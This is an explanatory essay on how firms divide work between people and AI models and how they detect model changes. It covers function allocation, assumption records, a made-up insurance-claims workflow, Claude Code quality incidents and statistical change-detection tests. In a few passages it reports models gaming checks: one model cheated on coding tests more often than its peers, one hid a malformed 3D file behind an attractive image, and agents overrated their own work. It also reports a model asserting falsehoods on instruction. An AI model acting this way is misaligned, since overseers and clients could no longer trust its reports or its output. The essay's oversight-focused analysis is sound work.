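# Dividing work between people and AI when each model release changes what the AI can do

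## Why a new model can invalidate a division of work

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to people, which go to machines and which the two share. It is part of human factors engineering, which fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them. Engineers make this decision when they design a cockpit or a power-plant control room, and offices now make it too, usually without using the term, when they let an AI model draft a report and have an employee check the figures. Every allocation rests partly on a belief about what the machine can do. That belief stays true for years with most equipment, but with an AI model it can become false as soon as the developer releases the next version.

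In the textbook procedure for dividing work, designers list the functions the system must perform, compare how well people and machines perform each one, assign the functions accordingly, and then build the result into hardware, procedures, staffing and training. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), describe the aim as getting the most from each side's strengths while limiting the effect of its weaknesses. Before any comparison, they also ask whether the whole system must be automatic, for instance for safety, and whether it can be. Designers can seldom answer yes to both, so most systems end up using both people and machines.

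People who do this work don't expect the first assignment to be right. According to the same review, nuclear researchers in the early 1980s treated allocation as something to revise repeatedly during design. But once a control room is built, what its machines can do changes only when somebody pays for new equipment, and the rules have changed slowly too. The Commission's guidance for reviewing allocations dates from 2012, and its main technical basis is a 1983 report, which the review now questions as a basis for modern automation.

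### The Fitts list and its date

The best-known tool for the comparison step is the Fitts list. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a research plan that ten psychologists wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board. The list, at the end of the third chapter, names six things that people do better, including judgment and improvisation, and five that machines do better, including speed and routine repetition. Many engineers have read it as a standing rule that each task should go to whichever side the list favours.

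Both halves of the original list by Fitts and colleagues compare people with "present-day machines" and use the verb "appear". The popular shorthand ("humans are better at, machines are better at") leaves out both qualifications. Fitts and colleagues warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. On judgment, they wrote only that no one had yet built this kind of ability into a machine.

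In a comparison of people and machines, the description of the machines goes out of date faster. People still need more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control after a signal, as the 1951 report stated. The report also recorded no success, as of 1951, in building a machine that could reason inductively, that is, draw general principles from a mass of observations. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a later review, counts AI among the technologies that in some cases match or exceed people at tasks once thought uniquely human.

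One argument in the 1951 report has aged in a more interesting way. Fitts and colleagues held that a machine has only as much flexibility as its designers built into it, whereas a trained operator can adapt to new equipment. They therefore recommended an important role for people in any system where new techniques keep arriving. The advice may still be good, but it assumes that each machine stays as it was delivered and that people do the adjusting at their own pace. An organisation that rents an AI model from a developer has a machine that somebody else keeps replacing. (Some researchers reject the whole approach because it treats people and machines as interchangeable, a criticism that the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports, together with a rebuttal, in connection with scales of automation.)

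### Releases, names and harnesses

A model release is when a developer makes a new or modified model available to users. On November 9, 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released an upgrade to its Claude line. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

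Software specifies the model it uses by name, such as `claude-fable-5-2` for Fable 5.2. Whether a name always refers to the same model depends on the provider's policy. An alias is a general name, such as an imaginary `assistant-latest`, that the provider can point at a different model at any time, so the provider decides when a firm using it changes models. A pinned version is a dated name, say `assistant-2026-11-09`, that refers to the same model until the provider withdraws it, so the firm can choose when to switch before that date.

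A model's behavior and availability can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists earlier announcements about Fable 5, including one about an update to that model's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. A question that the safeguards blocked before the update might go through after it. According to two other entries, Fable 5 became unavailable and Anthropic later restored access.

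A model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, splits up its work, manages what it has in view and checks its output. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fairly elaborate harness that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built to test models on freelance projects. The model works on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, where it can take screenshots, click and type. A separate critic agent opens the finished files and checks them against the client's brief, and the model revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The Center added the critic because the working agents tended to overrate their own output, so this part of the harness, like many others, is based on an assumption about what a model does badly.

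### What a release does to an existing allocation

A hypothetical firm uses a model to draft reports on biotechnology companies. An analyst reads the numbers off the charts and types them in, because the model often misreads charts. Nobody rechecks the model's explanations of the science, which have been sound for months. Each arrangement was sensible when the firm made it.

Suppose first that the new model gains an ability. Anthropic reports scores of 44.8% for Fable 5.1 and 73.4% for Fable 5.2 on a test of reading charts without tools. If the firm upgrades and changes nothing else, the analyst keeps typing in numbers that the model could often have read correctly. This wasted work is hard to notice because the reports are as accurate as before, though they cost more than they need to. Still, Fable 5.2 got roughly one answer in four wrong on the test, so the firm has reason to reconsider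 the task but not yet enough to hand it over.

A lost ability is more dangerous, since the people who might have caught the errors have moved on to other work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent organisations tried to evaluate Fable 5 and could not do so fully. Automatic filters screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and the system either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 has a similar arrangement in most Claude applications, where flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, an older model. If the imaginary firm's previous model answered such questions itself, the upgrade may have put a weaker model on the passages that nobody rechecks. The loss is in the product, while the underlying model improved. On Anthropic's protein-design test, Mythos scores rose from 79.1% to 85.1% between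 versions 5.1 and 5.2, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would expect the firm to get better answers after the upgrade.

A new model can also be worse than its predecessors in some respects. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often complies when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells it to assert something it would otherwise identify as false. An operator whose system prompt contained an outdated product claim might have unknowingly relied on the earlier model not to repeat it.

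In the remaining case, the new model has the same abilities as the old one but behaves differently. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved broadly like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn safety tests, but that its answers were longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction settings. If a helpline had assigned a counsellor to read every answer before it was sent, on the assumption that answers would be short, the counsellor would fall behind.

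Many teams let a model write code and have a person look closely only when the automated tests fail. That division works as long as passing the tests usually means the job is done. A new model that finds ways to pass without doing the job makes the tests less reliable, even if it is also the better programmer, and reviewers who look closely only at failures get no warning. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, ran several publicly available models through the same software tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any of the others.

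One release can bring all of these changes at once, in different tasks. A firm therefore cannot tell from a higher overall score whether its division of work has become wasteful, unsafe or merely awkward.

### How fast the machine side moves

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how quickly AI's abilities change. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them through freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a model with a harness that lets it carry out a task by itself, receives the original brief and input files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share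 of projects that pass.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best of six agents in October 2025 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

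In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported in the Remote Labor Index that most economically valuable remote work remained far beyond AI agents. A manager who read that had good reason to give all such projects to people. Thirteen months later, by the index's standard, the same decision would have been wrong for about two projects in five. More than half of the rise in the share of projects AI could complete came between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so if a firm had reviewed its division of work just before Fable 5.2 was released, the review would very soon have been out of date.

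The newer models account for only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also gave them stronger harnesses and up to 24 hours per project. In the first round of tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop. Each figure represents only a handful of projects, but the difference suggests that a new harness can also unsettle a division of work, even when the model stays the same.

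The index is a poor guide to which tasks have moved from people to AI. It leaves out work done with clients or in a team, which is a large part of many jobs. Managers also can't tell which tasks have moved by how long they take a person. When the Center grouped projects by the hours a professional had needed, success rates did not fall as the hours rose. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still fail at things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

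The Center's own staff ran into this problem when they tried to automate the evaluation of projects. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so they built an automated judge and tuned it until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. On newer models, the same judge was too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. Some of the newer work looked better than it was. GPT-5.5, for example, masked a malformed 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator, which a judge can catch only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. The judge still ranked the models correctly, and the Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress, but the staff went back to human evaluators to measure the automation rate.

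## Recording what the current division of work assumes

A firm can check its division of work against a new model only if it knows what the division depended on, and usually nobody has written that down. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which directed a 1983 study of how to divide control-room work in nuclear plants, found that designers mostly left the allocation undocumented. They had either never made it deliberately or not considered it important. The equipment in a finished control room shows which valves open automatically, but not why the designers chose that or what they rejected. An office that uses an AI model is worse off because even the allocation itself may exist only in a prompt and a few people's habits.

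The nuclear industry addressed this problem with documentation. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, applicants for a plant licence should give the technical basis for every allocation of work and keep the analysis current until decommissioning, so that engineers can consult it whenever they consider a modification. If a modification changes who does what, they update the allocation, though they may limit the new analysis to the functions involved. In October 2024 the Commission introduced a draft rule for advanced reactors that, according to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, would make submitting such documentation a licensing requirement. *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), a report by experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a final audit, partly to make sure that the documents are good enough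 for someone to reopen the decisions later.

The case for recording these assumptions rests more on experience than on experiment. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described simulator developers who worked from old data long after control engineers had changed the real displays, and teams that relearned the same lessons on project after project. A requirement alone doesn't guarantee that designers will allocate functions systematically. US defence rules already made allocation a step in the design cycle, yet the laboratory's contractor searched the literature and found no system whose designers had divided the control functions in an orderly way throughout.

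### What to write down for each step

For each step in the work, the record needs to include who does it, the reasons and evidence for that choice, the model version and settings, and what finding would change the choice.

"Who" includes whoever checks the work and whoever is responsible for it. The NRC asks applicants to count both the functions people perform themselves and their duties to monitor automatic functions, notice failures and take over. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, a NASA-funded project that ended in 2010, Johnson compared four ways of dividing an airliner's descent between pilot and automation, and separately counted the monitoring that arises when one party has the authority to act and another has the responsibility. A manager who signs letters that a model wrote is in the same position, so the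 record should include the time she needs to read them.

The firm should record why it gave each task to a person or to the AI, because a new model affects only some of those reasons. Oak Ridge National Laboratory recommended rating the person and the machine separately on each function, from unsatisfactory to excellent. If one is unacceptable, the other gets the function by default. If both are acceptable, one may be clearly better. When there is little between them, cost or the workers' preferences can decide. A legal restriction can override the whole comparison. A better model reopens the question if a person has a task because the earlier model was unacceptable at it, but not if the law requires a person. The firm should record embarrassing reasons too. The IAEA experts warned that designers may give a function to a person simply because nobody has specified it precisely, and a model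 that handles loose instructions well could remove that reason.

The evidence entry should describe a test, with its date and number of cases, or state that the evidence is one manager's impression after an afternoon of trying things out. The version entry should give the model's pinned name rather than an alias, which can later point to a different model. It should also include the prompt text, the harness version and settings such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

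The best model for the last entry, the finding that would overturn the choice, comes from safety engineering. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposed monitoring the assumptions behind a system's safety instead of general statistics such as maintenance backlogs. Each warning sign comes with the assumption it concerns, how and when somebody will check that assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. Her main example is the system that warns airline pilots of a mid-air collision. Its designers assumed that no commercial aircraft flies faster than 600 knots, so two can approach each other at no more than 1,200 knots. They also assumed that traffic might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and would go no higher for 20 years. It is easy to check whether assumptions with a number and a date still hold.

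Leveson recommends that people agree in advance on how to respond if an assumption proves wrong, because they tend to explain away bad news once it arrives. The finding also has to reach whoever makes the decision. Years before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, tests had disproved the assumption that its O-ring seals would fail independently, but nobody had entered the change in the database that the launch decision relied on.

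Leveson suggests listing any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely it is to fail, because people estimate such likelihoods badly. With a rented AI model, this test hardly shortens the list, because almost any belief about the model could fail at the next release. Ranking the assumptions by the harm their failure would do helps more. An early version of her approach identified 250 risks for NASA's shuttle safety organisation, most of which needed no continual checking, while the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month. She also documented the assumptions behind the collision-warning system without unreasonable effort, though she calls that experience anecdotal.

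### Kinds of assumption

People often confuse a model's ability to do a task with its reliability. A single success can show ability, but it takes many trials to establish reliability, which is how often the model succeeds and on which cases. A model that can read handwritten invoices might still misread one in ten.

Behavioural tendencies are what a model does when its instructions don't specify exactly what to do. It may follow them literally or guess what the writer meant, fill a gap or ask about it, and answer in a line or a page. People tend to adapt both prompts and harnesses to one model's tendencies, which is why Anthropic has been able to remove components from its own harnesses as models improved.

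Format assumptions cover what the software receiving the output may need, such as dates in a particular order. Assumptions about cost and speed determine how many cases the firm can send through the model and whether a human check is worth paying for.

The last kind of assumption is about the person who checks the model's work. A good checker knows the model's error boundary, the line between the cases it handles correctly and those it gets wrong, and checks the latter most closely. Oak Ridge National Laboratory treated the selection and training of operators as conditions that must be met for the allocation to work. It also warned that people who only monitor learn more slowly and keep a less effective mental model of the system. This was a judgement about control rooms, not a measurement of office workers, but if it also holds in offices, a firm that turns its experts into checkers is gradually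 losing the skill it relies on.

### An insurance-claims workflow

The insurer, figures and release notes in the following example are invented. The insurer handles home water damage claims in five steps, using the pinned model version `assistant-2026-11-09`, which it has tested on 200 closed claims.

The record for the second step, checking cover, might read as follows. The model compares the claim with the policy, proposes a decision and cites the relevant clause. A claims handler confirms the decision and is responsible for it. The firm chose this division because the model searches a long policy quickly, while handlers are better with ambiguous wording. In the test, the model decided 186 claims correctly. Eleven of its 14 errors involved endorsements, which are later amendments to a policy, so handlers now read every endorsement themselves. If a new model makes more than 14 errors on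 the same claims, or more than three that don't involve endorsements, handlers will go back to checking cover from scratch while the firm investigates.

The second condition is easy to leave out. If a new model made only ten errors, but all ten involved deadlines, it would look like an improvement even though the handlers would be checking for the wrong kind of error.

| Step | Who does it | Assumption | What would call it into question |
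|---|---|---|---|
| Extract facts | Model, with no separate check | Reliability: every field is right on at least 95% of claims (194 of 200 in the test) | Fewer than 190 of the 200 right; a release note about changes in how the model reads scanned documents |
| Extract facts | Model | Format: missing fields stay empty | A test claim in which the model fills a blank with a guess |
| Check cover | Model proposes, handler confirms | Behaviour: the model lists only the exclusions that matter, although the prompt asks for all that could apply | A release note that the model follows instructions more literally; a test claim that comes back with a dozen exclusions |
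| Check cover | Handler | Checker's skill: handlers notice a wrong clause | Handlers miss more than one in ten errors that a supervisor has planted |
| Estimate loss | Handler | Ability: the model cannot price damage as well as handlers, who came within 10% of the final settlement on 170 claims, against the model's 118 | A new model that comes within 10% on about 170 claims |
| Draft letter | Model, then a quick read by the handler | Behaviour: letters fit on one page and promise no payment before approval | A release note about longer answers; one test letter that promises money |
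| Draft letter | Model | Cost and speed: a draft arrives within a minute, for a few cents | A price rise; slower responses at the settings the firm uses |
| Approve | Senior handler | Company policy requires a named employee; the firm assumes she has four minutes per file | No model release by itself; logs that show approvals in under 30 seconds |

If the provider announces a model that reads photographs better and follows instructions more literally, the firm can go straight to the rows those changes affect. Better reading of photographs is a reason to rerun the loss-estimate test, but it doesn't show that the model will pass, because a model can recognize a wet ceiling and still misjudge the cost of the damage.

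The note about literalness leads somebody to check the exclusions. The old model listed only the two or three that mattered, but the new one does what the prompt asks and lists all 19, so handlers now spend several minutes on a list they used to take in at a glance. The model has lost no ability, and somebody who knows where to look can fix the prompt in five minutes.

Rows also affect one another. If the new model extracts facts almost perfectly, handlers will meet fewer errors and may get worse at noticing them, so the firm should repeat the planted-error test even if the release notes don't mention checking. The NRC similarly warns that plant modifications can affect how well people perform functions that seem unrelated to the change.

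### What the record leaves out

Some assumptions go unrecorded because the people who act on them haven't noticed them. At the same imaginary insurer, one handler has learned that the model confuses the policy number with the claim number on a certain broker's form. She corrects it in passing and tells nobody. The firm's error log shows no errors, so its managers believe that the first step needs no check. When she changes teams, the errors start to get through, and the firm may well blame whichever model it is using by then.

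Incident reports can reveal some of these assumptions. Busby, Hughes and colleagues (2003), in *How Distribution in Human Problem Solving Imperils Systems*, studied 59 incident reports from offshore installations and four reports on major accidents. They drew a simple causal diagram of each event, then asked what the people involved must have taken for granted. In one case a crane operator missed three "stop" messages because his radio channel had failed. He had in effect assumed that silence meant nobody had anything to tell him. In another, workers tried to clear an area before radiography by sending someone to look and by making an announcement. Both methods failed, probably because people relying on each thought the other was more effective. A handler can easily fall into the same arrangement with a senior approver or a model.

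Busby and colleagues sorted the assumptions they found into about 30 types and built a tool that prompts people to ask whether they are making the same ones. They inferred these beliefs from reports and did not claim to have diagnosed any single accident definitively. The tool had also seen little use when they wrote. More basically, Leveson points out that incident reports cover only what has already happened and that people don't report all their errors. With AI, incidents involving the old model may also be a poor guide to what the next one will get wrong.

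Interviews can reveal some of what nobody reports. The NRC expects applicants to interview plant staff before a new design or a modification about their experience with comparable systems, including degraded equipment, alarms, automation, procedures and training. A claims manager could ask handlers what they fix without reporting it, which outputs they never trust and which they have stopped reading. These interviews are best done before the switch to a new model, while people still remember the old one's quirks.

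A structured search can also find things that experienced staff have missed. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water treatment plant, where Dokas and colleagues used a method based on hers to look for early warning signs. They found 43, six of which the plant was already using. Management and staff thought 14 of the 43 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The trial covered only one plant and counted signs found rather than accidents prevented. Whatever method a firm uses, there will still be some errors that no entry in its record covers. When one occurs, Leveson advises adding the missing assumption and then finding out why nobody had thought of it, because other assumptions may have been missed for the same reason.

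## Noticing that the model has changed

A record of assumptions is useful only if somebody knows when to reread it. An announced release is an obvious time, but providers also make silent updates, which are unannounced changes to a model, its settings or its surrounding software. Users can detect these only from the output. In August 2026 a developer asked on a Google forum, under the title *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, why a model had begun to score short audio clips less consistently when the settings had been the same since April 15. The developer also asked whether Google offered a model name that always refers to the same version.

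### What can change under the same name

Pinning a model version protects a firm against changes to the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training and uses to compute its answers. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and gives every updated version a new ID.

Pinned names don't always contain a date. Since the 4.6 generation of Claude, a name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one fixed model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version. A firm can't tell from the name alone whether the model is fixed, so it has to look up the policy.

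Aliases can switch to a new model soon after its release. In 2025, Anthropic typically repointed its aliases within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* describes aliases that switch automatically whenever a new stable version comes out. On May 19, 2026, `gemini-flash-latest` began pointing to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). A product can also replace a user's saved model choice. One update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, changed saved selections of Fable 5.1 to the general name `fable`. The change took effect immediately for individual subscribers and after the organisation's approval for business customers.

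Pinning a model doesn't freeze the other software between the user and the weights. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each word from the model's probabilities) as parts that can change under a fixed ID, and says that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. The differences are sometimes larger. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how a routing error, a server misconfiguration and a compiler bug degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

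The table assumes that a firm uses the model either through a finished product, such as a chat application, or through an API, which lets the firm's own software send requests to the model.

| What can change | Example | Does a pinned version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Yes |
| Target of an alias | `gemini-flash-latest` moves to a new model | Yes, if the firm uses the pinned name instead |
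| Default reasoning effort | A coding tool has the model think less before it answers | No, but a firm that uses the API can set the level itself |
| System prompt | The maker of a product adds a limit on length | No, but a firm that uses the API can write its own |
| Context handling | A product deletes earlier parts of a conversation | No, though a firm that uses the API controls most of what it sends |
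| Safety filters | Harmless biology questions stop getting answers | No |
| Routing, hardware and sampling | Requests go to a faulty server | No |

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Three of these problems occurred in Claude Code within seven weeks. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's engineering postmortem, explains the causes.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the tool appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks. A dialog inside the product explained the change, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and on April 7 Anthropic reversed the decision.

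The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it quicker and cheaper to resume an idle session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the tool was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude lost more of that record, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which Anthropic believes had the same cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

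The third change came on April 16 with Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. Anthropic added a system prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, staff removed prompt lines to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

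All this looked like one vague decline to people outside Anthropic. People who kept the default setting got less reasoning starting March 4, but the bug affected only people who returned to an idle session. None of the three changes was in force from April 10 to April 16, and then quality dropped again for an unrelated reason. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

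Anthropic's staff didn't reproduce the problems at first either. Many used builds for testing new features instead of the public one. The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could consult the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

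The company has promised to have more staff use the exact public build, to run a broad set of tests on every model whenever the system prompt changes, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It says the fixes were possible because users sent in specific, reproducible examples. A firm that wants a provider to act on a complaint should therefore save the inputs and outputs.

Evidence of a decline doesn't necessarily identify its cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it first. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one suspected cause, a setting from February, hid the model's thinking from the screen without reducing it. The symptoms Laurenzo reported matched the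 causes that Anthropic later identified, though the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her report.

InfoQ also quotes a user who thought quality drops were obvious in interactive work but went unnoticed in automated pipelines until several tasks later. That seems right about pipelines, but the experimental evidence is less encouraging about whether people notice drops in interactive work.

### Whether people notice

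Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, recruited 252 people online and asked them to find other photographs of the person in a Civil War portrait. Each participant completed eight rounds, and in each round a facial recognition model returned a ranked list of candidates. The software chose at random between a model Microsoft released in 2017 and its 2021 successor. From the second round on, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous round.

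The old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20, and the new one ranked the true matches much higher. Participants could see the number of results and the waiting time for both rounds on the screen. Even so, across 1,764 comparisons they were right 48.87% of the time, no better than chance. They detected 56.98% of the real changes, but recognised only 38.38% of the cases where the model had stayed the same. They therefore reported a change slightly more often when there had been none (about 62%) than when there had been one.

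Participants' answers depended on how accurate each model seemed, while the number of results and the waiting time had no significant effect. The photograph nearly always changed between rounds too, so participants had to separate the effect of a new model from that of a new face. People at work have the same difficulty, because a run of bad answers may come from harder cases rather than a new model.

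The better model helped its users a little. They found 62.64% of the true matches in its lists, compared with 56.05% with the old model. They were no more precise, and when a list contained no true match, they picked a wrong face about as often. These figures understate the benefit because Mohanty and colleagues counted only true matches that appeared in the lists, and the new model's lists included more of them.

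Behaviour changed more clearly. With the new model, people spent 16.7 seconds less on each search, scrolled past about 12 fewer results, and had 46% higher odds of declaring a match when they compared two faces. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference. People had adjusted to the output without realising that the model was different. A claims handler who checks a model's decisions might do the same, accepting more of them as they start to look better.

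Participants completed only eight rounds of an unfamiliar task, whereas staff may use a model for months, and Mohanty and colleagues accept that longer use could make changes easier to detect. They also did not preregister the study or correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. The task was image search, which is quite different from drafting letters. The result is still evidence against relying on staff to report that a model has changed.

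For their second study, the researchers recruited ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. The users already knew the old model. The researchers told them a new one was available and let them switch between the two for two weeks, while each kept a diary about ten photographs. The participants preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One participant enjoyed the old model's long lists because the right face might be far down.

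They had conflicting theories about how the models worked. Some thought the new model was better at eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. One concluded that the new model could read words tagged on the photographs. Two felt that the old model was slower, though both models took equally long. They knew there was a new model but had no reliable idea of what was new about it.

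### Testing for a change statistically

A firm can also test for changes by comparing samples of output. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently even when it hasn't changed. The firm therefore has to check whether new answers differ from old ones by more than the old ones differed from each other.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that works as follows. The user fixes a set of prompts, say 25, and collects ten answers to each while the system is working well. Later the user sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects another 250 answers. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. It then calculates:

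difference = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones about as much as they resemble each other, so the result is close to zero. To estimate how far the result could be from zero by chance, the program pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, doing this perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of 1,000 random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.008, and a user who decided in advance to accept a false-alarm rate of 1% would conclude that the model has changed.

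The false-alarm rate matters more when the test runs often. A firm that tests every day with a 1% false-alarm rate should expect three or four false alarms a year even if the model never changes, and about 18 at 5%. The firm can repeat the test on fresh samples before anyone investigates. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a model had been altered by comparing its answers with those of the original. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected alterations such as watermarking and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money) with a median probability of 77.4%, though it was much less likely to detect the mildest loss of precision. In the summer of 2024, they used it on 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. At 11 of them, the output differed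 from that of the Llama weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Customers of a closed model have no published weights to compare with, but they can compare the model's current answers with its past ones.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing one endpoint every hour for a year costs $146 with Gao's method and $0.14 with its own. Its method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the leading candidates for that token were. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages and uses random shuffling as before. On a suite of deliberately altered small models, it also distinguished changed models from unchanged ones better than Gao's method did.

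Chauvin and his colleagues then watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 OpenAI endpoints in the sample. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two said they could not share details. The 37 suspected changes therefore have strong statistical support but remain unconfirmed.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return log probabilities. Their method searches for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with randomness turned down to the minimum, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change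 in the model is enough to break the tie. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one directly because the provider Together AI's public changelog showed that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to an entirely different model, despite the version number in the name.

Some errors are inevitable with so few samples. If two tokens are equally likely, three requests will return the same one a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. The 2026 paper includes a proof that, when a two-way tie collapses to a single token, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test with n samples on each side must add up to at least 1/2^(n+1). For three samples that is one in 16. In practice the researchers combined five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. The method failed at two endpoints that hide the model's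 reasoning, and a wider survey of 131 endpoints left out the expensive ones, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the most capable models.

A provider could also evade detection by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the old model. To prevent this, the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but it requires full access to a reference copy of the model.

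More important for most firms, a test covers only the product or API that its prompts go through. Anthropic's API was unaffected in March and April 2026, so monitoring it would have revealed none of the Claude Code problems. A test that asked for a single letter would also have missed a bug that began after an hour's pause. A firm whose staff use a finished product has to test that product with their usual settings and include some long sessions with a break in the middle.

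### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A model can set off an alarm without having become worse. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a coding test, the statistical distance between their outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Finding out what improved or got worse requires item-level tests, which compare old and new answers case by case.

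An early dispute shows how easy it is to misread such a difference. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version ignored the instruction to work step by step. OpenAI offered both versions, labelled by date, so this was not a silent update, but many ChatGPT users already suspected GPT-4 had deteriorated and took the paper as proof.

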